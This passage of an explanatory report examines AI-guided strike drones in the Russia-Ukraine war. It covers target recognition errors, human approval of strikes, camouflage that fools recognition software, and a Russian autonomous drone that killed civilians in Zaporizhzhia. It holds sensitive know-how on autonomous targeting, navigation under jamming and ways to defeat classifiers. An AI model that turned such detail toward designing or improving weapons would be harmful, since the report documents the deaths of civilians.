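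The officer said his corps wanted to strike so far back because each vehicle there carries more and Russia has far more road to protect. Close to the front, supplies travel in a backpack or a car, which might carry 40 litres of fuel. Farther back they travel in trucks, then in long-haul lorries and trains, and a single tanker holds several tonnes. He did not mention that a larger share of the traffic there is probably civilian.

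### From the planned route to the dive

Ukraine's defence ministry described how a middle-strike flight works in June 2026. Before launch, software plans a route around Russian air defences, using the terrain, gaps in radar coverage and the estimated reach of each system. An operator then flies the drone towards a "designated target grid", according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. At the grid, onboard systems take over navigation and targeting.

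When the software recognises a target in the camera's video, it marks the target with a lock marker and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry gives the example of an air defence position, where the software picks out a launcher or a radar. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports that jamming is often heaviest near fixed targets, so the software takes over roughly where an operator is most likely to lose the link.

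The grid resembles a search area, but the ministry did not give its size or say that the drone must stay inside it. Military maps commonly use grid squares 1 km across. If the ministry meant one of those, it would tightly limit the search for a stationary radar, but a truck at 60 km/h would cross the square in a minute.

Crews that hunt trucks seem to use longer areas. The Azov officer said commanders divide a road into sections, give each unit a section and send drones there in "hunting mode". He did not say what happens when a drone reaches the end of its section, or when a truck it has locked onto drives out. Without a rule for those cases, a drone could start its search inside its assigned grid or road section and attack outside it.

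### Terrain matching

Terrain matching lets a drone work out its position from the ground below. Before launch, the crew loads satellite pictures into the drone's memory. In flight, a camera films roads, rivers and other features, and software looks for the part of the stored pictures that best matches the view. The drone uses the map position of that part as its own, and a series of such fixes shows its track. The American Tomahawk cruise missile used a version of this method in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out.

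The ministry said drones need this because Russia jams and spoofs satellite navigation more than 50 km behind the front. Spoofing, which sends false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position, is worse than jamming for a drone with an area limit. The software can detect when a jammed receiver gives no position, but a spoofed receiver could place the drone inside its grid when it is over a village.

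Terrain matching does not use radio signals, so neither method affects it directly. It can still make errors, because open fields, water and fresh snow offer few landmarks and one road junction can look much like another. Matching the wrong junction could put the drone kilometres off, far more than the 200-metre error in the earlier example. The ministry published no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how wide a margin a crew should leave around the grid.

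### Where a person approves the target

The ministry's account includes no step at which a person approves the target after the drone reaches the grid. The software "automatically designates the target", according to the account quoted in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026). People choose the grid beforehand, and Konyk reports that the software locks on when it identifies "the designated equipment or structure". A planner who sends a drone against a known depot or radar may therefore have approved that specific object before launch, much as with a cruise missile.

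A truck cannot be chosen as a target at launch, because nobody knows then which vehicles will be on the road when the drone arrives. A person has to approve the truck during the flight or leave the choice to software.

Footage the Azov Corps published in late 2025 shows an operator approving an attack while the drone is in flight. benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, a summary of a report in the German newspaper Bild, describes the operator's screen. Green boxes surrounded possible targets, and purple boxes marked targets the software had already recognised. A box turned red only after the operator approved an attack with the cursor. The software could follow several objects at once, but the operator could leave any of them alone.

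The ministry may have left this step out of its June account because it was explaining what the software does. The Azov officer's interview suggests that the step still existed, at least in his corps. He told TWZ that the software could recognise and engage a target without an operator, but that corps policy left the decision "exclusively" to the operator. In the same answer, however, he said that a person "usually" decides and that the process could run without one "if necessary". He did not say what would make it necessary, though a lost link is the obvious possibility.

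Other accounts also describe a human choice. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider in August that the operator picks the target, as 24 Kanal reported. The Hornet stays in contact through a Starlink satellite terminal, but sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive can break the signal, and the drone then completes the attack using its target lock. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote in September, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that a human still makes the decision to strike.

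Human approval was therefore probably normal in the middle-strike campaign. But by the officer's account it was unit policy, which a commander could change between flights without altering the drone.

Some of the pressure to change it has little to do with jamming. The officer put jamming at only about 10% of Russia's effort to stop drones, which also includes nets, interceptor drones and people with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads. He valued the software partly because it lets a crew launch several drones at once. An operator with four drones near their targets has less time to examine each picture. In prm.ua's *"New paradigm" of modern warfare* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, similarly asked how people will manage decisions that faster autonomous systems suggest.

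One military reason for caution also weakens with distance from the front. Sergey Sumlenny, who runs a Berlin research centre, told Bild that Ukraine was not flying fully automatic strike missions because the front was too chaotic and a drone might hit friendly equipment. A hundred kilometres behind Russian lines there is hardly any Ukrainian equipment to hit, but there are still civilians.

### Fedorov's disclosure about Crimea

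Ukraine has also tested a drone that chooses targets by itself, with no radio connection to a pilot and no approval needed during the flight, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister. In an interview published on 31 July, Fedorov said the drone had been tested in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

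Fedorov was in a good position to know. He had run the ministry for six months, whereas Kokhanovskyy was describing a test by a unit he did not belong to. Fedorov also had an interest in this weapon, which he named among the technologies he would like to work on if he moved to a private company. Even so, he said that nobody had yet mass-produced it.

The only limit he mentioned was on the number of drones, not on what each one may attack. Kramer's article gives no search area, target class or time limit for the tests, and doesn't report how many strikes there were or any results.

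Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that nobody had reported deaths from the Crimea tests. That is weak evidence that nobody died, because the drone could not send back video, the strikes took place in Russian-controlled territory, and people there would have had trouble telling this drone from the many others that Ukraine flies at Crimea.

Fedorov had spoken more generally in the spring, when Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, raised the objections of human rights groups. He replied that "the risks are not as high as you think". His aides said the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers. If the Crimea drones followed the same approach, their target classes would at least exclude people on foot. But the aides were describing Ukrainian targeting software as a whole, and "mostly" allows exceptions.

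### How far a list of target classes can protect people

Limiting a drone to one class of target protects civilians best when they own nothing that looks similar. Missile launchers and military radars have few civilian lookalikes, so the ministry chose a favourable example. Military trucks are much harder to distinguish because they often look like civilian ones.

The Azov officer said that intelligence gives crews priorities, such as a certain type of vehicle with certain types of cargo. A camera may be able to recognise a fuel tanker by its shape, but it can't show whether the fuel is for an armoured unit or a hospital generator, or what is under a tarpaulin. Crews need another source of information about cargo, and the officer would not discuss how the intelligence works.

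A priority is also weaker than a prohibition. A fixed list stops the software from attacking anything not on it, while a ranking only sets the order of attack for the software or the operator. Under a ranking, a drone that finds no tanker before its battery runs low might attack an ordinary lorry instead. The officer's remarks are consistent with either a fixed list or a ranking.

Even with a fixed list, somebody has to set a confidence threshold, the recognition score above which the software marks an object. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, in which the software marks something that is not a target, but increases misses, in which it fails to mark a real one. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every real target scores higher than everything else on the road.

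The army loses an opportunity, and perhaps a drone, when the software fails to recognise a real target. A false alarm can kill a civilian driver, and the army may never learn of it if the link was down. This gives the army a reason to set the recognition threshold too low, even if nobody intends to hit civilians.

### Why a third of the marks can be wrong

The share of wrong marks depends heavily on the mix of traffic. In an invented example, 100 trucks pass along a road, 10 of them military and 90 civilian. The software marks 90% of the military trucks and wrongly marks 5% of the civilian ones. On average it marks 9 military trucks and 4.5 civilian trucks, so a third of its marks are wrong, and a drone that dived at the first truck it marked would hit a civilian one about a third of the time.

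The result is poor, even though both rates sound respectable, because there are nine times as many civilian trucks as military ones. A small error rate among the civilian trucks therefore produces many mistakes. In the table, either the software or the traffic varies, while the total stays at 100 trucks. All the figures are invented.

| Road and software | Military trucks marked | Civilian trucks marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
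|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 90 civilian; 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| Same road, higher threshold; 70% detection, 1% false alarms | 7 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Same road, but the class is simply "truck"; 90% of all trucks marked | 9 | 81 | 90% |
| 50 military, 50 civilian; 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 45 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 1 military, 99 civilian; 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 0.9 | 4.95 | 85% |

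If the class is "truck", 90% of the marked vehicles are civilian, even though the software has correctly identified every one as a truck. The people who defined the class made the mistake. A 5% false-alarm rate is possible only if the software can distinguish army trucks from others by their appearance, and Bondar's account of what Ukrainian software can tell apart gives little reason to think it can.

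The last two rows are for the same software on different roads. Most marks might be right near the front, where few civilians still drive, but the same drone could be wrong more often than right on a main road between two occupied cities. RFE/RL reports that the campaign has destroyed trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. No published count gives the proportions of the two, but a hit rate from the front can't be assumed to hold on a highway 150 km behind it.

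Requiring an operator's approval can remove many of these errors. If the operator in the first row rejected 80% of the wrong marks and 10% of the right ones, 8.1 military and 0.9 civilian trucks would remain marked. The share of wrong marks would fall from a third to a tenth. The benefit would be smaller if the operator saw only the same small, blurred image that the software had misclassified, or approved a mark because the software had made it.

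Commanders can also reduce the error by choosing roads or hours with little civilian traffic, which requires no change to the software. RSIS reports that Ukrainian drones dropped mines on the R-280 highway in occupied southern Ukraine, which led to travel restrictions on one section in May 2026. If restrictions kept most civilians off a road, a larger share of the remaining trucks would be military. But someone would have to check that civilians were staying away, since people may still need the road for food, work or medical care.

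Official testing has mostly measured whether drones hit their targets. In a trial that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in September, seven companies flew multirotor drones fitted with guidance modules. Each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and the ministry said the trial led to recommendations to buy their systems.

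The published scenario includes no civilian vehicles, so software that locked onto any moving vehicle could have passed. These drones were smaller than those used for mid-range strikes, but the same omission would matter more on a road that civilians also use. Three attempts would also be too few to measure false alarms. If software wrongly marks 5% of civilian trucks, testers would have to show it 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

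### Decoys

The ministry also claims that its software can tell real equipment from decoys, the dummy launchers and vehicles that armies put out to attract fire. According to Konyk, it compares an object's geometry, surface and engine heat. Each could help identify an inflatable launcher, which may have slightly wrong proportions, reflects light differently from painted steel, and has no engine to warm up.

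The ministry gave no test results, though. It says the drones carry optical cameras, but an ordinary daylight camera can't detect engine heat, so that part of the claim would apply only to drones that also have a thermal camera. Even then, heat is not a reliable sign, because a real launcher that has stood for hours with its engine off may be as cool as a dummy.

The claim offers limited reassurance about civilian safety, because the software looks for signs that an object is a real vehicle. A grocer's lorry also has the right proportions, a steel body and a warm engine. Software could reject every decoy and still be unable to tell that lorry from an army supply truck.

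Ukraine also has a stronger incentive to stop its drones from hitting decoys than to stop them from hitting civilian trucks, because crews will complain about drones wasted on decoys, while a hit on a civilian truck can be mistaken for a success.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026 Russian bloggers began sharing pictures of army trucks covered in white stripes. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, quotes one blogger describing the paint as an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. James Patton Rogers, a drone-warfare expert at Cornell University, thought this was almost certainly the purpose. Pictures in TWZ show two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, which extend over the wheels and tyres.

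The paint is meant to exploit a weakness in how recognition software learns. University of Texas navigation researcher Todd Humphreys explained in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a striped truck no longer looks like the pictures in the software's training data. A person would still recognise the truck, but software that relies on a few specific features may not. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this "brittleness".

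Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrained the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Ukraine is well placed to do that, since Kramer reported in May that it had more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos, and strike drones can film new patterns as they appear. An expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that the effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether the paint changes how the vehicle appears on a thermal camera.

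Nobody has published a test of the stripes against Ukrainian drones, so their effect is unknown. They should matter least when an operator chooses the target, because a person can still recognise the truck and lock on to it. A simple tracker that follows visual contrast might hold a striped truck more easily than a plain green one. Russia's decision to paint its trucks suggests that it takes recognition software seriously, but does not suggest that the drones were attacking without approval.

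If the stripes work, they could increase the danger to civilians even though they appear only on army trucks. In the invented example, suppose the paint halves detection of military trucks from 90% to 45% and leaves false alarms at 5%. The software then marks 4.5 military trucks and 4.5 civilian ones, so half its marks are wrong instead of a third. A drone that kept searching until it found something to mark would be more likely to hit a civilian truck. Developers might also lower the confidence threshold to detect the striped trucks, which would add false alarms.

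Retraining could reverse this. Zebra stripes visibly distinguish the army's trucks from everyone else's, which the class "truck" does not do. Software trained on the patterns could score striped trucks higher and ignore plain ones, and an operator could tell them apart at a glance. Civilians would benefit only while Russia kept painting its trucks and private drivers did not copy the stripes for protection. Ukraine would also have to stop attacking unpainted trucks, including any army trucks that Russia had not yet painted.

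## The Molniya strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026

Software that correctly recognises its target class can still endanger civilians if the class describes something civilians use. The clearest example is from Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that the drone had no pilot and that its software had selected the final target.

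### The morning of 6 July

Two early news reports described the attack as a drone strike without mentioning AI. Glavnoe.in.ua reported that evening that a drone had killed an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man and injured nine other people, including an eight-year-old boy. RBC-Ukraine reported that the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov (not the former defence minister with the same surname), said the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there.

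The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a student it says was 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. It places the explosion near the station rather than on it. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone could not get past a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded close to people who had taken shelter.

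Meduza reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, so the governor may have been describing damage from another one, or he may have counted the building as part of the station. The difference matters because a direct hit on a fuel tank, unlike a collision on the way there, would have been evidence of what the software was aiming at.

### A Molniya without a radio

The standard Molniya needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukraine can jam. The autonomous version carries only a camera and a computer, which it uses to navigate, search for a target and make the final dive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who inspected the V2Us, said the day after the attack that it does not use satellite navigation either, in NV's *Defense advisor warns Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration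 next*.

Ukraine says Russia began testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia in May. Ukrainian crews first shot some down with interceptor drones in late June (sUAS News, *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time*, 2026). On 3 July Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using them "en masse" around the city (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

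Russia was still using far fewer of the new version than of ordinary Molniyas. It typically launched up to ten of them at various times of day, sUAS News reports. If that means ten a day, the total would be about 300 a month in the Zaporizhzhia area. Beskrestnov told Radio NV that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month. The autonomous version, which Russia was using against an inhabited city, was probably still on trial in early July.

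Many drone detectors work by picking up a drone's radio transmissions, so removing the radio also removes that warning. Beskrestnov warned that a detector "no longer saves you". He added that the new Molniya shows up poorly on radar and gives off little heat, so defenders may notice it only when it is almost overhead. People at a petrol pump would then have less time to take cover.

Local air defence officials told the Times that the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but said they didn't know why. Petrol stations may have been chosen because they don't move, look much alike and may burn visibly when hit, which would let developers confirm a hit by a drone that can't send back video. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thought the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could fix them.

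### What the wreckage proves

Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped Molniyas. The reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision, inside each. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza points out. Outside readers therefore have to judge that drone partly from similar ones.

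The officials said the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator. An explosion could have torn the antennas off, but this is less likely because some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. An operator could not have steered such a drone by radio or aborted its attack. As with the V2Us that had no modem, it is still unclear whether software chose the target or the drone flew to stored coordinates.

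None of the group of about six drones was transmitting, including the one that caused the deaths. A pilot flying by radio needs video from the drone, so a radio pilot is very unlikely. A pilot could still have used optical fibre. Beskrestnov warned in July that Russia was testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which would also give off no radio signal. However, a fibre-optic drone should leave a spool or fibre in the wreckage, and the officials described only cameras and computers.

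A drone flying to preprogrammed coordinates could still use a Jetson, because terrain matching takes a capable computer. DroneXL goes too far in arguing that such a drone would have no use for one. Investigators found stored terrain images on the module, which are good evidence of how the drone kept to its course. But a drone could use such images to reach a fixed point without recognising anything when it got there.

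The strongest evidence for onboard target choice is the module's unencrypted code. Ukrainian experts said they could read in it which kinds of object the developers had trained the module to recognise and attack. A drone that only flew to coordinates would not need such a list. If the experts described the code correctly, the software was built to choose a target in the camera image, which the V2U's hardware alone could not have shown.

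Only the experts' description of this code is public. The reported target on 6 July was "most likely" the propane tanks, which is a weaker claim than DroneXL's later phrase "a propane-tank classifier". Reports also differ on which drone's code the experts read. Meduza attributes the unencrypted module to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Another Molniya from the same series of attacks probably ran similar software, but its crew could have loaded a different list of targets.

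The drone's code can show what it was able to attack, but not what it picked on a particular flight. A saved camera frame with a mark around a tank or a log of the software's choices would be much better evidence, but the officials' published findings include neither. The point of impact can't show what the drone picked either, because the target was out of reach behind a building.

Investigators may struggle to recover more. Beskrestnov said that an intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit to set off the explosive if somebody opened the top cover. The Russians may have left the computer unencrypted because they expected the explosion to destroy it before anyone could examine it.

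Ukraine has an interest in publicising a Russian drone that kills civilians without a pilot. But reporters saw some of the hardware, and the findings support one another. Very likely nobody was controlling the drone at the end of its flight, and its software was likely choosing what to hit. It is plausible, but less certain, that the software had chosen a propane tank.

### People chose the station

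According to the investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software chose only the aim point, the exact object to hit once it arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to "fully autonomous targeting", a phrase that obscures how much people had already decided. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the weapon a preprogrammed tool, trained in simulation to hunt specific objects.

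Ukrainian licensing law puts the exact addresses of fuel stations in a public registry, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is hitting Ukrainian fuel stations 20 times a week* (2026). A crew could choose a station from the registry without AI or a reconnaissance flight, then load a route to it.

A drone that dived at stored coordinates for the same petrol station would have endangered much the same people. The software could make the attack more damaging by finding a tank or a pump, where a drone guided only by coordinates might hit an empty corner of the forecourt. It could also correct a small navigation error at the end of the flight. Both abilities improve the attacker's aim, but only after the attacker has chosen to strike a petrol station in a city.

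Human control would not necessarily have protected anyone, because piloted drones can attack petrol stations too. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, posted a video in July of nine strikes on stations in the Kharkiv and Sumy regions. On 6 July, a pilot with a working link might have seen the apartment building and turned. A pilot with the same orders might then have flown the drone round the building and hit the tanks, possibly killing more people. However, a link would at least have let somebody break off the attack.

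### Why a small area and a precise class did not help

A petrol station is a very small area in which to let a drone choose its target. If the plot measures 60 by 60 metres, the 500-metre circle used earlier to illustrate the Chasiv Yar test is about 220 times as large. A small area protects the people outside it, so choosing one station made an attack on a market across town less likely. An even smaller area would have done little for the customers, staff and people sheltering nearby, because they were in or beside the station.

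The reported target class, propane tanks, was also precise. Propane tanks stay in place and probably look more alike than army trucks do, so recognition software should make fewer of the errors that put civilian lorries at risk on a shared road. But better recognition would make the attack on a petrol station more dangerous, because the main danger there comes from correct identification. Even if the software never mistook anything else for a propane tank, every drone that worked properly would dive at one beside people filling their cars.

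Software that recognises fuel tanks could also direct a drone to an army depot with no civilians nearby. A commander reviewing either the list of target classes or the area would therefore need to know both where the drone was going and what it was meant to hit there. In Zaporizhzhia, both the location and the intended target indicated a civilian site.

Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, says the stations have no military significance. Russia could argue that soldiers buy fuel at them, and Paton Walsh and colleagues list soldiers among the people who stop there. Even if some soldiers used this station, a camera used to find a tank could not show whether any were there or how many civilians stood beside them. The head of Ukraine's oil and gas association said people had also used stations during blackouts to keep warm, drink hot tea and prepare milk for babies.

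Recruitment offices, the other reported test target, have a stronger connection to the army. But an office can look like any other building on the street, so a target class based on appearance would add little protection, and the crew would need to have the right address.

The drone exploded at a building it was supposed to pass, and the people who died were near that building's wall, not beside the tank it was reportedly aiming for. An area rule may control where the software is allowed to attack, and a class rule may control which object it selects, but neither covers the approach. A drone that crashes on the way still carries live explosive, and in a city there are people under most of the route.

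Physical barriers may help more. In May the mayor of Kharkiv, Ihor Terekhov, urged station owners to install covers over their pumps, because nearly all the strikes there had targeted the pumps. A barrier can stop a small drone whether a person or software chooses the aim point. It might also hide the pump from recognition software, though a crew that knew the address could aim at coordinates instead.

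### Whether this was the first

CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's wording is easier to defend because it allows for earlier deaths that nobody could trace to software.

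In early May 2026 Kharkiv's mayor, Terekhov, said that Russia was attacking the city's petrol stations with AI-equipped V2U drones programmed to hit them. He counted 15 strikes on 11 stations in a week, and the attacks on 1 May caused casualties, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026). The article gives no forensic evidence for his claim about the drones. According to DroneXL, in some test flights Russia limited the V2U's autonomy to the last stretch, after a person had picked the target, so finding a V2U at the scene would not show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

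The wider campaign makes individual attacks hard to classify. The *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) from ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts, lists at least 14 petrol stations attacked in front-line regions in the week of 6 to 12 June. Ukrainian officials told CNN that Russia had hit over 200 stations in June and July. Kharchenko counted 54 strikes on stations in Zaporizhzhia in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed and 29 injured.

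Three people died on 6 July, and UNN reported one death from a strike on another of the city's stations on 9 July. Together, these would account for all four deaths. Most of the 54 strikes therefore killed nobody. Kharchenko's figures do not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, so they can't show whether the software made an attack more or less deadly.

Ukraine has also attacked petrol stations. According to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian forces intensify attacks on gas stations in Russia's Belgorod, Kursk regions*, the independent Russian outlet Agentstvo counted 51 Ukrainian attacks on stations in those two regions in July, up from 13 in June. The count does not identify the drones as autonomous.

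### Nvidia's reply and the Russian coverage

The Times sent its photographs of the computers to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed the Jetson Orin, a civilian product costing several hundred dollars. The company denied selling it in Russia. According to The Insider, Nvidia said that resellers offer the computer widely and that it cannot track each unit after a sale. Nvidia saw only photographs of the hardware, so it could not confirm what the software did.

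The module had already turned up in other Russian weapons, including the V2U and a version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. On 12 August Ukraine's military intelligence service reported another in the S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. Markings dated that module to March 2025, after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia, but such restrictions are difficult to enforce on a computer this common.

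Russian outlets have presented the autonomous Molniya as an achievement, but their information came from a Ukrainian source. On 1 July Infox.ru described an earlier strike by a pilotless Molniya on a Ukrainian facility as a success, and in September Lenta.ru reported that the drones could find and hit targets on their own. Both articles relied on Beskrestnov, so neither independently confirms his account. Russia's state arms group Rostec had offered the Molniya for export at a June exhibition in Belarus, under the name Lightning 13. Rubicon's video is more direct evidence about the choice of location, because the unit was advertising its own attacks on petrol stations.

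### From one station to the first warehouse

By September, Beskrestnov was describing a looser kind of order, in which a crew could tell a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it saw. His interview is reported in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He was explaining what the technology allows, not describing a particular strike. If Russia uses it this way, people choose only a direction and a type of target, and no longer the specific site.

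The building that the drone hits would then depend heavily on its exact path. After 20 km, a five-degree heading error puts a drone about 1.7 km to one side, where a different warehouse may come into view first. Stored terrain images could reduce the error, but the crew would still not have approved a particular building. A warehouse roof may look the same whether the building holds artillery shells, groceries or parcels.

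Beskrestnov said Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline", and he expected it to do the same with Shaheds. Shaheds fly farther, so a crew could give the same order for places far behind the front, where a larger share of warehouses is likely to be civilian.

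## Time limits and what a drone does when it loses its target

A drone programmed to attack the first warehouse it detects also needs an instruction for what to do if it detects none. A timeout could end the search, or make the drone stop tracking a target that has disappeared behind a building. Another timer could disarm or detonate the explosive if the drone found no target.

### What reporting shows about timers

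Public reporting has not revealed any of these timers on the drones described so far. Makers usually give distances instead. NORDA's figure for Underdog is 2,000 metres, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that drones with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 can fly the last 500 to 1,000 metres without a link. Neither figure comes with a time limit. CSIS describes the guidance on Russia's standard Molniya as a way to complete the mission if the signal fails, and a timeout would partly defeat that purpose. When Kokhanovskyy described the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, he said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," according to Tom's Hardware, and did not mention a timeout.

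Some of these drones may still have timers that nobody has made public. An army has reason to keep a timeout secret, since an enemy who knew it could hide a vehicle in smoke for slightly longer than the limit. A timer can also exist only in software, so inspecting the wreckage would not reveal it. Ukrainian experts read the code of an autonomous Molniya, but their published findings cover its target classes and stored terrain images, not time limits.

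NORDA's field trial does not show whether Underdog has a timeout. According to The New York Times, the drone came close to the car within seconds and the pilot then broke off the dive, so even a fairly short timeout might not have run out.

Unexploded drones are also ambiguous evidence. Some of the Molniyas that came down around Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate, but either a timer that disarmed the explosive or a faulty fuse could have caused that. Beskrestnov described a booby trap under a Molniya's cover, so an intact drone on the ground may still be dangerous to anyone who finds it.

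CSIS reports that Russian engineers made a reconnaissance version of the V2U by replacing the warhead with extra batteries, and added a parachute so that it could land after its mission. CSIS describes no parachute or similar landing system for the armed version.

### Losing the link before choosing a target

What a drone should do next depends on whether it has lost its link to the pilot, its target or both. If it has lost only the link, it can continue the attack. If it has lost only the target, the pilot can take over. If it has lost both, its software has to follow a preset rule.

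The best-described rules are for drones that lose their link before the pilot has chosen a target. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, TFL-1 has a cruise mode that keeps the drone on its trajectory when jamming cuts off the pilot, until control returns. NORDA's version climbs to regain contact instead.

Cruise mode makes sense if a jammer affects only a short stretch of the route. But at 20 metres a second, the drone flies 1.2 km for every minute without control. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives no maximum time or distance for the mode. If there is none, a drone that never regained contact could carry its explosive well past the place where the pilot meant to look for a target.

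### After a lost lock

The simplest response to losing a target is to keep flying straight. This can work against a parked tank, as TWZ pointed out about the early Ukrainian videos, but a moving truck may no longer be where the drone is heading. The drone then hits somewhere else, endangering anyone near the point of impact. Where it hits depends partly on the angle of its dive. Calibre Defence notes that the V2U can dive almost vertically, while the Lancet often comes in at a shallower angle. A drone in a shallow dive can fly past the target and hit a house behind it.

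A drone that searches again after losing its target may recover it, but may also pick the wrong one. Suppose a truck moving at 10 metres a second disappears behind trees. After five seconds it could be up to 50 metres from where the drone last saw it, and after 30 seconds up to 300 metres. The longer the drone searches, the more other vehicles it may find within that distance. If the software accepts one of them, the pilot's choice of the truck no longer protects the people in the other vehicles.

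A drone that climbs away takes its explosive farther from the people below, at least for a while, and may regain its link. The Fourth Law's TFL-2, a module for drones that drop bombs, already includes a similar manoeuvre. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that after releasing its bomb, the drone gains altitude, leaves the area and returns control to the operator, but the article does not describe what the module does if it loses the target before release. A bomber could in principle keep its bomb and leave, though an FPV drone can't separate itself from its warhead so easily.

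Returning to the crew would preserve the drone, but it requires enough battery and reliable navigation. It also brings a live explosive towards the crew and over anyone living along the route. Few commanders would want to take that risk for a cheap drone built for a one-way flight.

The remaining option is to end the flight on the spot. A deliberate crash stops the drone from wandering, but the drone may explode among people unconnected to the original target. Disarming the warhead first would lower that risk but still leave explosive on the ground for a farmer or a child to find. Destroying the drone in the air would leave less behind, but fragments would fall on anyone underneath. Any of these may be acceptable over an empty field, but none is safe over a crowded street, so a timeout protects people only if the drone also has somewhere safer to go.

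### Breaking off and attacking again

*Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, an undated sales paper from FLIR, an American maker of sensors and guidance software, contrasts older locks with a system that can revise an attack already under way. With an older lock, once the pilot selects a target, the drone flies straight at it until it hits something or loses track. It has little ability to check whether the attack still makes sense or to recover if something goes wrong.

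FLIR's alternative adds a second layer of software above the tracker. During the attack, this layer keeps checking the drone's position relative to the target, the tracker's confidence level, the state of the drone's navigation and any operational constraints. If the attack no longer meets the set conditions, the drone can break off by itself. It may then wait in a holding pattern, move to a better position, meet a reconnaissance drone or attack again. The Ukrainian serviceman Bison said existing terminal guidance could not begin such a second pass on its own.

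FLIR also offers software that recognises an object again after something has blocked the camera's view. It combines the object's texture, shape and heat instead of relying mostly on visual contrast, which could prevent some of the errors that led the Lancet to hit debris. It would be less helpful for distinguishing two vehicles of the same model, such as army trucks or delivery vans. FLIR gives no error rates for such cases, and its paper contains no evidence that the system has been used in Ukraine.

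This automatic abort could protect bystanders if the lock slipped onto a wall and the software's confidence fell. But most of the checks FLIR lists concern whether the drone can still hit its target. If a family walked up to a truck that remained in clear view, the drone could keep tracking the truck accurately and continue its attack. FLIR's "operational constraints" might include a rule about people nearby, but the company does not give one as an example.

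Repeat attacks also extend the time since a person last judged the target. A drone might begin its first dive at a truck 20 seconds after the pilot's decision, abort, and dive again several minutes later. By then the truck might have stopped outside a clinic. A limit on the total time since the pilot's decision would cover both the dives and the waiting between them. A limit on the number of attempts would not fully solve the problem, because the drone could wait a long time between two of them.

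### How long the decision has to last

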